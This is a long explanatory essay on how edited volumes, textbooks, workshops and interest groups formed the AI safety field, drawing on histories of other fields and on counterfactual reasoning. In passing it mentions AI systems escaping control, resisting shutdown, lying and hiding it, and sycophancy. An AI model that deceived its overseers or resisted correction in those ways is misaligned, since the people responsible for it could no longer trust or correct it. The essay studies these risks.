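# Edited Books, Textbooks and Workshops in the Formation of the AI Safety Field

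## What research-community infrastructure is and what speeding up a field would mean

AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control involving artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Around 2000, the subject consisted of scattered essays. It has since gained textbooks, courses, edited volumes, regular workshops and associations. These make up its research-community infrastructure, the shared means by which researchers find each other and each other's work. Building this infrastructure is a large part of field-building, which is deliberate work to increase the number, skill or coordination of researchers in a field. It is hard to establish whether all this made AI safety grow or improve faster than it otherwise would have, partly because "faster" can mean several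 things.

### The problem of a young field

A doctoral student in an old discipline starts with a syllabus, a set of journals and a supervisor who knows the field's leading researchers. A young field offers little of this. Its papers are scattered across older disciplines, its vocabulary is unsettled, and newcomers cannot tell what to read or whom to ask.

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected and analysed the existing alignment literature. It argues that this literature is opaque and hard for young researchers to enter, partly because researchers share ideas across many media, from web forums to preprints, in order to share them quickly. Several subfields were also developing in parallel, which adds to the reading. A survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), likewise argues that the variety of research directions raises the barrier to entry, so both newcomers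 and experienced researchers need well-organised overviews.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three things that machine-learning papers mean by "AI alignment":

- Task reliability: the system does what its users want it to do.
- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends. A recommender system that works exactly as its owner wishes can fail this test.
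- Takeover avoidance: a future, very capable system does not pursue harmful goals of its own and escape human control.

These goals can conflict. Researchers who worry about misinformation want language models to invent fewer falsehoods, but those who worry about takeover may object to the same work because it makes models more competent and does not by itself make them controllable.

Related terms have the same problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that definitions of alignment are not all compatible, and notes that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as a working definition. Some AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents and others use it to mean alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that such uses may directly contradict what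 safety engineers mean by the word. "AI security" can refer to protecting AI systems from hackers or to the effect of advanced AI on national security.

That last example comes from *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which recommends a standard taxonomy because shared terms could speed up learning and coordination. Jha and colleagues would rather keep the meanings separate and label them, and they even propose separate reviewer pools and conferences for the different ideals of alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite for the related split between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the immediate social effects of algorithms. The two groups exchange few ideas, and the paper proposes shared research programmes and venues to change that. Before considering speed,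 organisers therefore have to choose between a common venue, which exposes people to rival ideas, and separate venues, which give them reviewers who share their aims.

### Four kinds of infrastructure

An edited volume is a book of chapters by different authors, which editors select and arrange. Webster (2020), in *The Edited Collection*, distinguishes it from conference proceedings and handbooks. Its chapters are about as long as journal articles. The editors often ask for changes and usually write an introduction that states the common problem and points out where the chapters disagree. The publisher sells the book as a coherent whole under its own title. Conference proceedings record an event, and the usual presumption is that every paper goes in. For a handbook, editors commission contributors to cover each part of a subject, generally one that people already think important, and Webster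 notes that handbooks seldom treat an emerging field.

An edited volume brings together a young field's scattered work from several disciplines, with an argument for why it belongs together. Critics suspect such volumes of weak quality control, incoherence, long delays and few readers, though Webster considers several of these charges overstated. In Webster's 2018 survey, which drew 363 responses from humanities scholars, 56 per cent had been advised within the previous five years not to publish in edited collections. When asked about the health of their discipline, just under a third thought book chapters essential and only 4 per cent thought scholars should avoid them. When asked about their own careers, four times as many thought chapters a waste of time. A volume may therefore help a field while somewhat hurting its contributors' careers. Webster surveyed only humanities scholars, so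 computer scientists might see the balance differently.

A textbook sets out what a learner needs in an order they can follow. It affects what newcomers read and also the vocabulary they use, because its author has to choose definitions and keep to them for several hundred pages. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) lists among its goals consolidating fragmented knowledge, making core ideas more precise and lowering barriers to entry. The Center for AI Safety, announcing the book in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, said it was written because understanding AI risk takes knowledge from several disciplines that no single text had yet combined. The risk is that a textbook can settle terms and priorities before there is enough research to justify them.

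At a workshop, people can find out whom to ask, which they can't do from either kind of book. A workshop is a small meeting on one subject, either free-standing or attached to a larger conference. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosts many of them. In *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask for in-person discussion of unfinished work, and say good workshops have helped to "crystallize common problems" and to compare competing frameworks. They also expect some form of community building. Each workshop has seven to nine hours of sessions, with considerable free time in between for individual conversation. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks that its one-day workshops focus more on new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary areas than the main programme does.

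A special interest group (SIG) is a standing subgroup of a professional society or institution, devoted to one subject. Unlike a workshop, it continues from year to year. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has run such groups for decades. ACM's *Structure and Functions of a Typical SIG* describes groups with elected officers, newsletters, email lists, conferences, awards and travel grants. New officers take over these activities from their predecessors. New groups form when enough people see a use for one in a new area of research, while others change their name or merge as specialities shift. According to ACM's *SIG Governing Board*, the groups sponsor more than 170 conferences, workshops and symposia. ACM considers face-to-face contact critical to spreading new and competing ideas, though arranging such contact is part of its business.

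### How AI safety became a field

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) divides the history of AI existential safety into three periods. This is the part of AI safety concerned with dangers on the scale of human extinction, so the account leaves out much work on more ordinary failures.

Until about 2000, writing on AI safety was mostly speculation. Alan Turing, writing in 1950 about whether machines could think, admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the "singularity" took up the idea and raised the possibility of human extinction. None of the three had a formal framework or any systems to observe.

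The first institutes appeared in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to build safe advanced AI, but later turned to the dangers of advanced AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Online communities formed around the same questions. Researchers also began to reason more mathematically. They modelled an AI system as an agent that maximises expected value, and worked out why such an agent might resist being switched off or gather resources, whatever its final goal. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* collected these ideas in 2014.

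From 2012 onwards, deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) began to produce striking results, which, together with the attention to Bostrom's book, drew researchers and money into the field. New institutes opened, technology companies started their own safety research, and experiments on real systems joined the theoretical work. Even so, Burden and colleagues counted "still only hundreds" of people working on existential safety when they wrote. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), the field still had no independent conference, although safety workshops and panels had become regular at NeurIPS, ICML and the general AI conference AAAI.

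*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to shared origins in technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering. It dates their formation as fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use. The two accounts give similar dates for the field's formation but different origins.

The history also helps explain why the field's terms are confusing. Burden and colleagues report that vocabulary became more standard in the second period. But Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when researchers concerned with takeover used it, and find that other academics and companies then adopted it for other purposes. A small community had roughly agreed on what the term meant, and the field's growth seems to have weakened that agreement.

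### Four meanings of "speeding up"

Someone who maintains that a book or meeting sped up a field could mean any of these:

1. More people do research in it.
2. They produce more papers.
3. Ideas spread and combine sooner.
4. Solutions to the problems that matter arrive earlier.

An invented example shows how a field can speed up by the first three meanings but not the fourth. Ten researchers study how to detect lying by language models, and each publishes one paper a year. A foundation pays for a two-day workshop. Four students who attend take up the subject, and the next year the fourteen researchers publish eighteen papers. Two groups that had never heard of each other meet at the workshop and combine their methods within a month. Without it, they would have needed a year to find each other's work. The field has clearly sped up by the first three meanings.

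But all eighteen papers use the same test, a set of conversations in which the researchers instructed a model to lie. The problem that matters is a model that lies without instruction and hides it. Nobody at the workshop knew how to build a test for that. If solving that problem requires such a test, publishing eighteen papers instead of ten brings a solution no closer. The workshop could even delay a solution by drawing away the one person who had been working on the test.

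*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. They have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results reveal about alignment. The paper focuses mainly on research by AI agents, which could produce so many results that people miss the connections between them. Many findings could then share one error without anyone noticing, leading people to wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Human researchers make such errors too, but according to the paper, theirs are likely to be easier to catch.

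Headcounts still have some value, since any of the four additional researchers might think of the missing test. More research may lead to earlier solutions, but the probability depends on what the new researchers work on.

### Counterfactual and selection effects

Suppose 40 of the people who attend a workshop later publish on AI safety, but 35 of them would have done so anyway. The workshop's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is five additional published researchers, though the organisers might report 40. If the workshop cost $100,000, that is $20,000 for each additional researcher, compared with $2,500 if all 40 are counted.

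Comparing attendees with other people does not by itself solve the problem. Say that among 100 similar-looking students who stayed at home, 10 later publish on safety. The gap between the groups is 30, and it has two parts:

(40 − 10) = (40 − 35) + (35 − 10) = 5 + 25

The five are the effect of the workshop, and the other 25 are a selection effect, a misleading difference that arises because participants already differed from non-participants. They applied because they cared about the subject, or the organisers picked them because they showed promise.

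Nobody can observe the figure of 35, and small errors in it greatly change the estimate of the workshop's effect. If the true figure is 38, the workshop added two people, and if it is 30, the workshop added ten. The subtraction also leaves out other effects. The 35 may have published a year sooner because they attended, which speeds up the field without changing the headcount. Students who did not attend may have learned from the papers that came out of the meeting. Some of the five may have left other useful research to work on AI safety.

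With AI agents in place of people, researchers can compare the same team with and without a shared resource. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a team of five AI research agents working to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. When the experimenters removed the forum where the agents read each other's results, the team's score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature review cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. These results are only suggestive, because each condition was run once and the two scores before removal were already about six points apart. They also cover only software agents on one narrow task, but the design is the right one for measuring the effect of a shared resource.

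Measuring how a book or workshop affected AI safety requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and the available kinds of evidence differ in how well they provide one. Theory and case histories from other fields can suggest how a book or meeting might help, but each field developed only once. Contents pages, programmes and membership lists establish what existed in AI safety and who took part, so at best they show the actual outcome. Experiments come closest to showing what would have happened otherwise. Some assign people at random, and others are natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a cancelled conference separates similar people into affected and unaffected groups. Most of them concern other sciences, however, and applying them to AI safety takes a further assumption. Surveys ask attendees to guess what they would have done otherwise, and cost-effectiveness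 models build on similar guesses. Publication data can track researchers, papers and collaborations over many years, but only in the history that took place. Ethnography, the close observation of a community at work, can reveal how ideas and newcomers move through the field, though not how many would have arrived without its books and meetings.

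## How earlier research fields formed: theories and case histories

Historians and sociologists disagree about whether a shared method, a circle of people who know one another, or money and jobs come first in a new research field. The order matters to anyone building infrastructure for a field, since a textbook or summer course can speed up the field only if it arrives early enough to change what people do next. Each of the main theories implies an order, which can be roughly checked against the histories of molecular biology, chip design, early AI and several less successful fields.

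### Textbooks and agreement

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought that textbooks come after researchers agree and pass that agreement on to the next generation. His theory rests on the "paradigm", which he describes in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* as a past achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, but open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's work on light was one example. Kuhn calls research that builds on such an achievement "normal science".

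Electricity is one of his main examples. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. One school took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought electricity was a fluid. Some of its members tried to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked did more than anything else to win the field over to his theory. Researchers could then stop arguing about fundamentals. They built special equipment, studied fewer phenomena in more detail, and began writing short articles for each other instead of books for any interested reader.

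According to Kuhn, fields have usually acquired specialist journals, societies, a place in the curriculum and a reliance on textbooks along with their first paradigm. A testable implication is that textbooks should follow consensus, since before then there is no settled way of working to teach.

Two of the exceptions Kuhn allowed matter for AI safety. He left out medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside need, and AI safety is partly engineering. He also limited the pattern to the period before "the paraphernalia of specialization acquired a prestige of their own". Once a journal or society confers standing, people have a reason to found one before they agree on anything. AI safety formed long after that change.

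Kuhn thought that before a field has a paradigm, a book is a normal way to report original work, and that a great book can create the paradigm. Newton's *Opticks* and Lavoisier's *Chemistry* defined for a time which problems were worth studying. An edited volume in which rival schools argue would also suit this early stage.

Even a well-timed textbook can mislead students about their field's history. Kuhn argued that textbooks make a science's past look like steady progress towards its present problems. Chemistry textbooks, for instance, credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, but Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that no such thing existed. This distortion does little harm to daily research in a mature science, but in a field that still disagrees about its problems, it could lead students to believe that earlier researchers had settled them.

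### Two textbooks that came early

A textbook helped to create agreement in the field of chip design. During the 1970s, specialists at semiconductor firms designed most chips, following rules tied to their own factories. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre worked out a much simpler set of rules that a computer science student could learn in a term. They published these rules in *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting many thousands of transistors on one chip.

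Mead and Conway tried out draft chapters in university courses before the book appeared. Conway taught one such course at MIT in 1978, and the students received working chips they had designed soon after it ended. The next year, students at about a dozen universities sent designs over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and Conway's group had more than 80 of them manufactured together on shared wafers to save money. Within a few years, over a hundred universities were teaching the method.

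This contradicts the simple prediction, although Kuhn's exception for technology covers it. The textbook could precede consensus because its contents could be tested quickly. Students could see whether their chips worked, and if a chapter produced bad chips, teachers could correct it before the next term. AI alignment has no equivalent test for the problem of controlling very capable systems, so a mistaken chapter on that subject might go uncorrected for years.

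Bioethics is a second counterexample, with a different cause. Luke Muehlhauser investigated its history for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He relies heavily on the historian Robert Baker, who reports that in 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Doctors hadn't written a textbook because there had been no market for one. When instructors suddenly needed a book, they found *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and generations of medical students learned to reason from its four principles: autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence and justice.

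Doctors and bioethicists had reached no consensus on those principles. Many doctors resented the newcomers, who were often theologians or philosophers and were more cautious about new medical technology. The book succeeded largely because there was no established authority on medical ethics to compete with it. Baker's comparison with Europe supports this. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. A textbook can therefore settle a field's terms too early, at least where teachers have to teach the subject and have nothing else to use.

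### Invisible colleges

Kuhn's theory explains little about how researchers find each other. The sociologist Diana Crane studied this in the late 1960s, and her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* made the term well known. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* gives her definition of an invisible college: a network through which a subgroup of researchers in an area communicates. Such a network has no officers, premises or membership list. Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology.

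Crane found networks with a few very productive people at the centre. In a test of the idea, published in 1969, she found that a tie to even one of these people connected less productive scientists to a large network of influence and communication. The boundaries were loose, since the scientists she asked chose people who had never published in the area as often as people who had. If she is right, a workshop spreads ideas mainly by introducing newcomers to one or two central researchers, and a workshop that those researchers skip should achieve much less.

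Another of her studies, *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969), followed one problem area in sociology for 25 years. It reports that about a third of the area's innovations dated from a time when only 5 per cent of its authors had published. The most widely used innovations seem to have spread by personal influence, and only when highly visible scientists were associated with them. In the last decade of the period, researchers produced and accepted fewer new ideas. The study covers only one area of sociology, but it suggests that a field's number of researchers and its supply of new ideas can peak decades apart.

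Crane thought that this kind of spread could explain why the number of authors in a field often follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. If N people have published so far and K eventually will, the curve obeys

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where r is the growth rate at the start. The formula separates two effects that a book or meeting might have. Raising r makes the field grow sooner, and raising K makes it larger in the end. Take a field in which 5 per cent of the eventual authors have published. At r = 0.3 per year, it needs about 9.8 years to reach the halfway point, and at r = 0.4 it needs about 7.4. An organiser who brings about that change has gained the field almost two and a half years without adding anyone to its final size. At the 5 per cent mark, however, growth per author is still 95 per cent of its initial rate, so the curve looks almost exponential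 and the data can't yet show where it will level off.

Looking back in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Crane called her model "in a sense, highly speculative". Her data were limited, and she had built a theory of change over time from studies done at a single moment. She thought later research had mostly supported it. Critics objected that she had not explained how invisible colleges form and had assumed that rapid growth requires them. Crane's own specialty began in a way that fits her theory, when the historian of science Derek de Solla Price invited her and several others starting similar work to a small conference in his office at Yale.

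### Early AI: a workshop and a collection

The best-known founding meeting in computing took place at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had proposed it the year before, in a document that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted ten people to work together for two months, but participants came and went over the summer. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, a little over half of what they had asked for.

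The workshop disappointed McCarthy, its main organiser, as a research project. He later complained that the participants held to the ideas they came with and exchanged little. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the most impressive result, a program that proved theorems in logic, but had done most of the work on it beforehand. The group produced no joint report and no common method. Newell and Simon did not like the new name and went on calling their work "complex information processing".

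The workshop gave the subject a name that others adopted, and it brought together several of the field's later leaders. McCarthy and Minsky started a laboratory at MIT, Newell and Simon built up another at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and McCarthy later founded a third at Stanford. This history fits Crane's theory better than Kuhn's, since a small network came first and agreement on method did not follow. But most of these people were already working on thinking machines, and some already knew each other, so there might have been almost as many AI researchers without the workshop.

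Seven years later, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought* (1963). Most of its chapters were reprinted papers, including Alan Turing's 1950 essay, Arthur Samuel's paper on a program that learned to play checkers, and a survey by Minsky. The editors divided the book into work on building intelligent machines and work on simulating human thought, two aims that the field had not reconciled. Minsky also contributed a long indexed bibliography. Someone outside the few active laboratories could now read the main papers in one volume, without needing to know whom to ask for copies.

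Feigenbaum and Feldman used the book's royalties to set up the Computers and Thought Award for young researchers. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence first gave the award in 1971, to Terry Winograd, and has since taken over the funding. Prizes mostly reward people who are already doing well, so the award is little evidence of whether the book brought more such people into the field. But it gave a young field a regular way to recognize promising newcomers.

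### The phage group and its summer course

Nicholas Mullins, another guest at Price's meeting, developed the idea of the invisible college into a sequence of stages. Researchers with a common interest begin as a loose group. They become a network when they communicate regularly, a cluster when they and their students gather in a few places, and finally an established specialty. According to Quality Research International's summary, the last step comes when the students succeed in their own right and the work outgrows a single institution. Most groups fail before then, and success depends on having a coherent research programme. A course or meeting should therefore do little for a group unless the group already has such a programme.

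Mullins's main case in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) was the phage group. Its members studied bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, because these offered a simple way to investigate heredity. The physicist Max Delbrück was at the centre of the group. According to Bionity, an online encyclopedia, he drew many biologists and some physicists into the work in the early 1940s, and in 1944 he promoted the "Phage Treaty", a call for everyone to use the same few strains under standard conditions. This made results from different laboratories much easier to compare.

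The summer course came a year after the treaty. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (1993), a memoir from the US National Academy of Sciences, records that Delbrück organised the first one in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State and was the main instructor for the first three. The laboratory ran the course for 26 years in a row and opened it to physicists and biochemists as well as biologists. The course depended on the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, who had given up research on fruit flies to work on bacteria and phages. A network, a common method and a sympathetic host were therefore in place before the first students arrived, much as Mullins's sequence predicts.

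Molecular biologists were slow to organise formally. Delbrück said that the phage group "wasn't much of a group" and that its first principle was to tell each other everything without caring who got the credit, according to a remark reproduced on the website *Phage Takes*. As late as 1969, molecular biologists were still debating whether to found a professional society. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) listed the arguments against one in its annual report: researchers were too interested in their work to sit on committees, a new body might offend existing societies, and it would soon become rigid and keep outdated fields alive. For many years, the laboratory's annual symposium had served in place of a society. Attendees could expect to meet most of their friends there and hear the unpublished results they needed.

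Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) claimed that many of the most distinguished biologists took its summer courses before making their famous discoveries, and that they often learned there "what was important to do". The laboratory was describing its own courses, and it writes in the same passage that it must choose bright students. This selection makes it hard to tell how much the courses contributed to the students' later success.

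Seymour Benzer's career shows how hard it is to separate the phage course's effect from the selection of people who took it. Benzer earned a doctorate in physics in 1947 and did early work on the solid-state physics behind the transistor. According to the Harvard teaching page *Benzer Phage System*, Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* inspired him to switch to biology. He then met Salvador Luria, one of Delbrück's closest collaborators, who suggested the course. Benzer later built a phage system so sensitive to rare genetic events that he could map the inside of a single gene. The course did not make him a biologist, since he had already decided to become one, but it may well have determined which organism he worked on and saved him a year or two of getting oriented.

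The course's most plausible contribution was practical skill. Maloy argues in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* that new methods often let scientists answer questions they previously could not, and that the phage course and its successors gave generations of researchers hands-on experience of such methods. These techniques are easier to learn by being shown than by reading a paper, and the course let a physicist learn to grow and count phages in a few weeks rather than through a long apprenticeship.

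The laboratory has since used the format for other young fields. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (2024) traces one course, first held in 2013, to a social gathering on the last day of a 2011 symposium in Suzhou, China. There, the president of the laboratory's Asian branch suggested the course and recruited several speakers as instructors. Histories can document a link of this size well. Without the symposium, these people probably would not have started that course in 2013, but it is much harder to tell whether synthetic biology would now be any smaller.

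### Resources, recruitment and status

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat new fields as something like political movements. A scientific or intellectual movement, as Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, use the term, is an organised effort to change how people in some area think, against resistance from others in it. An interview by Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four propositions. In short:

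1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are dissatisfied with the main ideas of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
3. The more local settings it has for sustained contact with potential recruits, the more likely it is to succeed.
4. Its success also depends on presenting its ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of people already in the field.

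Under the third proposition, recruitment depends on sustained contact, so a graduate programme or a course of several weeks should recruit more people than a two-day conference with the same speakers. Frickel goes further in the interview, where he says it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science, and that ideas win when their champions organise support for them. If he is right, a field's growth is weak evidence that its ideas are correct.

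Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, fits the theory closely. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Drawing on a history by Steven Teles, Muehlhauser credits much of its early success to Henry Manne. Manne ran multi-week economics seminars for law professors, a similar programme for federal judges, topical conferences, and fellowships for economists who wanted a law degree. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of the seminars. The John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative funders put at least $4.45 million into the field between 1985 and 1989. Once elite law schools such as Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt pressure to follow.

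The same political movement's early public-interest law firms also had money and staff, but they fared much worse. They were organised by region, depended on local businessmen who dropped their principles when these cost them money, and had few ideas of their own beyond opposing liberal ones. Law and economics had many ideas. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered a major law review taking only four days to accept articles based on ideas he had just had. Manne's seminars brought people to a subject where useful work remained to be done, and they probably would not have done as much for a subject without such work.

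Research on fairness in machine learning followed a similar path on a smaller scale. Computer scientists had already published influential work on the subject when Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NeurIPS in 2014. The workshop became annual and moved between several larger conferences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used to predict reoffending was biased against Black defendants, and a burst of theoretical papers followed on whether different definitions of fairness could hold at once. A free-standing conference opened in New York in February 2018. It joined the ACM the following year and later took the name FAccT.

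Here the workshops clearly came before the conference, and they gave its founders a group of authors, reviewers and likely attendees. Starting inside NeurIPS also gave newcomers an easy way to look in on the subject while attending a prestigious meeting, in line with the third proposition. But machine learning was growing very fast, and public controversy over algorithms was pushing people towards fairness research. Each workshop was partly a response to existing interest. Nobody can tell from the dates alone whether the conference would have come in 2018, 2020 or not at all without the first workshop.

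### Fields that stalled

Muehlhauser examined two fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, that had infrastructure but stayed small for decades. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can't currently save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler brought it to public attention in the 1980s.

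Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both had books and organisations. Cryonics had a founding book, Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, as well as membership societies and magazines. Molecular nanotechnology had almost everything a field-builder would try to create. Drexler published the popular *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and the technical *Nanosystems*, which students could use as a textbook, in 1992. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, which held regular conferences from 1989 and later awarded an annual prize. But when the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the early 2000s, the money went mostly to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler's programme was marginalised.

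Muehlhauser suggests, with considerable doubt, that advocates in both fields courted the general public before they had done much technical work and dismissed the nearest established science, which was cryobiology in one case and chemistry in the other. On this account, the established scientists resented the publicity and shut them out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who Muehlhauser notes may be biased, cryobiologists changed their professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. In Frickel and Gross's terms, both movements had places to meet, but their conferences brought together believers, not the graduate students they needed, who were in departments run by people the advocates had insulted.

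A simpler explanation is that the central claims were too doubtful to attract scientists, and Muehlhauser accepts that this could account for all of it. DNA nanotechnology, by contrast, had far less publicity than Drexler's programme but much better experiments. The chemist Ned Seeman began working on building structures out of DNA in the early 1980s, and for many years few others joined him. Many more groups entered the field in the 2000s, after the techniques had become good enough for striking demonstrations such as folding DNA into chosen shapes. This fits Mullins's view that a group needs a research programme people can carry out, and it suggests that conferences and books mostly increase the effect of whatever a field already has to offer.

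### Missing failures and reversed causes

Muehlhauser concludes from his cases that the "obvious" ways of building an academic field, including workshops, conferences, courses and fellowships, have mostly been tried and often work. But this conclusion rests on a sample that favours successful fields. He found his cases partly through earlier studies of philanthropy's achievements, and chose among them by how closely they resembled AI risk research in 2016 and how much useful material existed about them. Small fields that failed early are seldom documented, so they were less likely to be included.

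Studying only the fields that succeeded can be very misleading. Suppose 200 groups of researchers try to start a field, and 160 of them hold regular workshops. One group in ten succeeds, whether or not it holds workshops, so 16 of the 20 new fields held them. A historian who studies only these 20 will report that 80 per cent of successful fields had workshops, which looks like good evidence for holding them. But 144 of the 180 groups that failed also held workshops, which is the same 80 per cent.

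Some research deliberately includes failed fields. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* compares co-authorship in several emerging fields, including carbon nanotubes and quantum computing, and adds cold fusion as an example of a "pathological" science. It describes the formation of a successful field as intellectual and social unification. Co-authorship can show scattered groups joining up, but not whether meetings caused this or a good discovery brought everyone to the same meetings.

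The second problem affects even a balanced set of cases, because organisers start workshops when they see interest rising, publishers commission textbooks when they expect students, and foundations prefer subjects that look ready to grow. Infrastructure and growth will then appear together even if the infrastructure contributes nothing to the growth. They can also share a cause. Delbrück founded the phage course and also recruited people to phage research by force of personality, so a historian can't treat the course as independent of his other influence on the field. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had been funding molecular biology since the 1930s, is another possible shared cause.

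Timing can rule out some causes. The phage course could not have created a network that existed before 1945, and the Dartmouth workshop could not have inspired a program that Newell and Simon had largely finished. A book or course that came first might have been a cause, but coming first is weak evidence that it was. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the $10 million to $20 million its early funders spent, but says this is hard to know for sure.

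Frickel, whose theory depends on such histories, told Muehlhauser that researchers can learn relatively little from case studies alone about the wider conditions that make movements succeed or fail. He wanted them to compare movements across disciplines, countries and decades, as scholars of political protest had done by coding newspaper reports. In 2014 he was still looking for a systematic way to find the movements to compare.

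## Edited books on AI risk and safety

Between 2008 and 2018, four edited volumes brought the study of dangerous AI from websites and institute reports into academic publishing. The first listed AI among many threats to humanity, the second printed a debate, the third grew out of a journal issue, and the fourth mixed well-known essays with new chapters. Each shows a different way an edited volume might help a young field, but it is hard to tell how much any of them did, because many of their best-known texts were already online.

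### A list of dangers that included AI

Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković edited the earliest of the four, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which Oxford University Press published in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks* brought together about 25 specialists on subjects from asteroids to totalitarian government. Baum (2009), reviewing it for *Risk Analysis*, describes 22 chapters. The early ones cover long time scales, human bias and methods. Thirteen more cover one danger each, grouped under nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. AI comes under unintended consequences, with climate change, pandemics, physics experiments and social collapse.

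A contents page like this establishes a list of topics. Before 2008, researchers mostly studied each of these dangers in a separate community, and few would have put AI beside nuclear war. This book gave AI a chapter of equal standing. Baum was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support, and he thought global catastrophic risk was emerging as a distinct field. He also wanted a sequel, partly to keep together the community that had formed around the book.

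Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the AI chapter. He argued that people wrongly imagine a future AI as a kind of person, although human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. An AI that could improve its own design might become far more capable very quickly, perhaps too quickly for anyone to correct its goals. He therefore thought researchers should work out in advance how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably benefits people. Such an AI might also protect humanity from the other dangers in the book.

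The chapter was available online long before the book was published. The Korean translation of Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, dates the draft to 31 August 2006, 22 months before publication. When Yudkowsky announced the draft online, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI*, which his institute had self-published in 2001. Yudkowsky (2007) also released the text under a licence that let anyone copy it unaltered. Formal publication therefore did little to make the chapter more available, but it gave academics a respectable reference, and papers on AI risk from the following years cite the published version.

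Including AI in the book's list of risks had a drawback. A 2009 review in *Disaster Prevention and Management*, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, called the book entertaining and described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction". It mentioned hostile AI in the same sentence as an invasion by space aliens.

### Critics beside proponents

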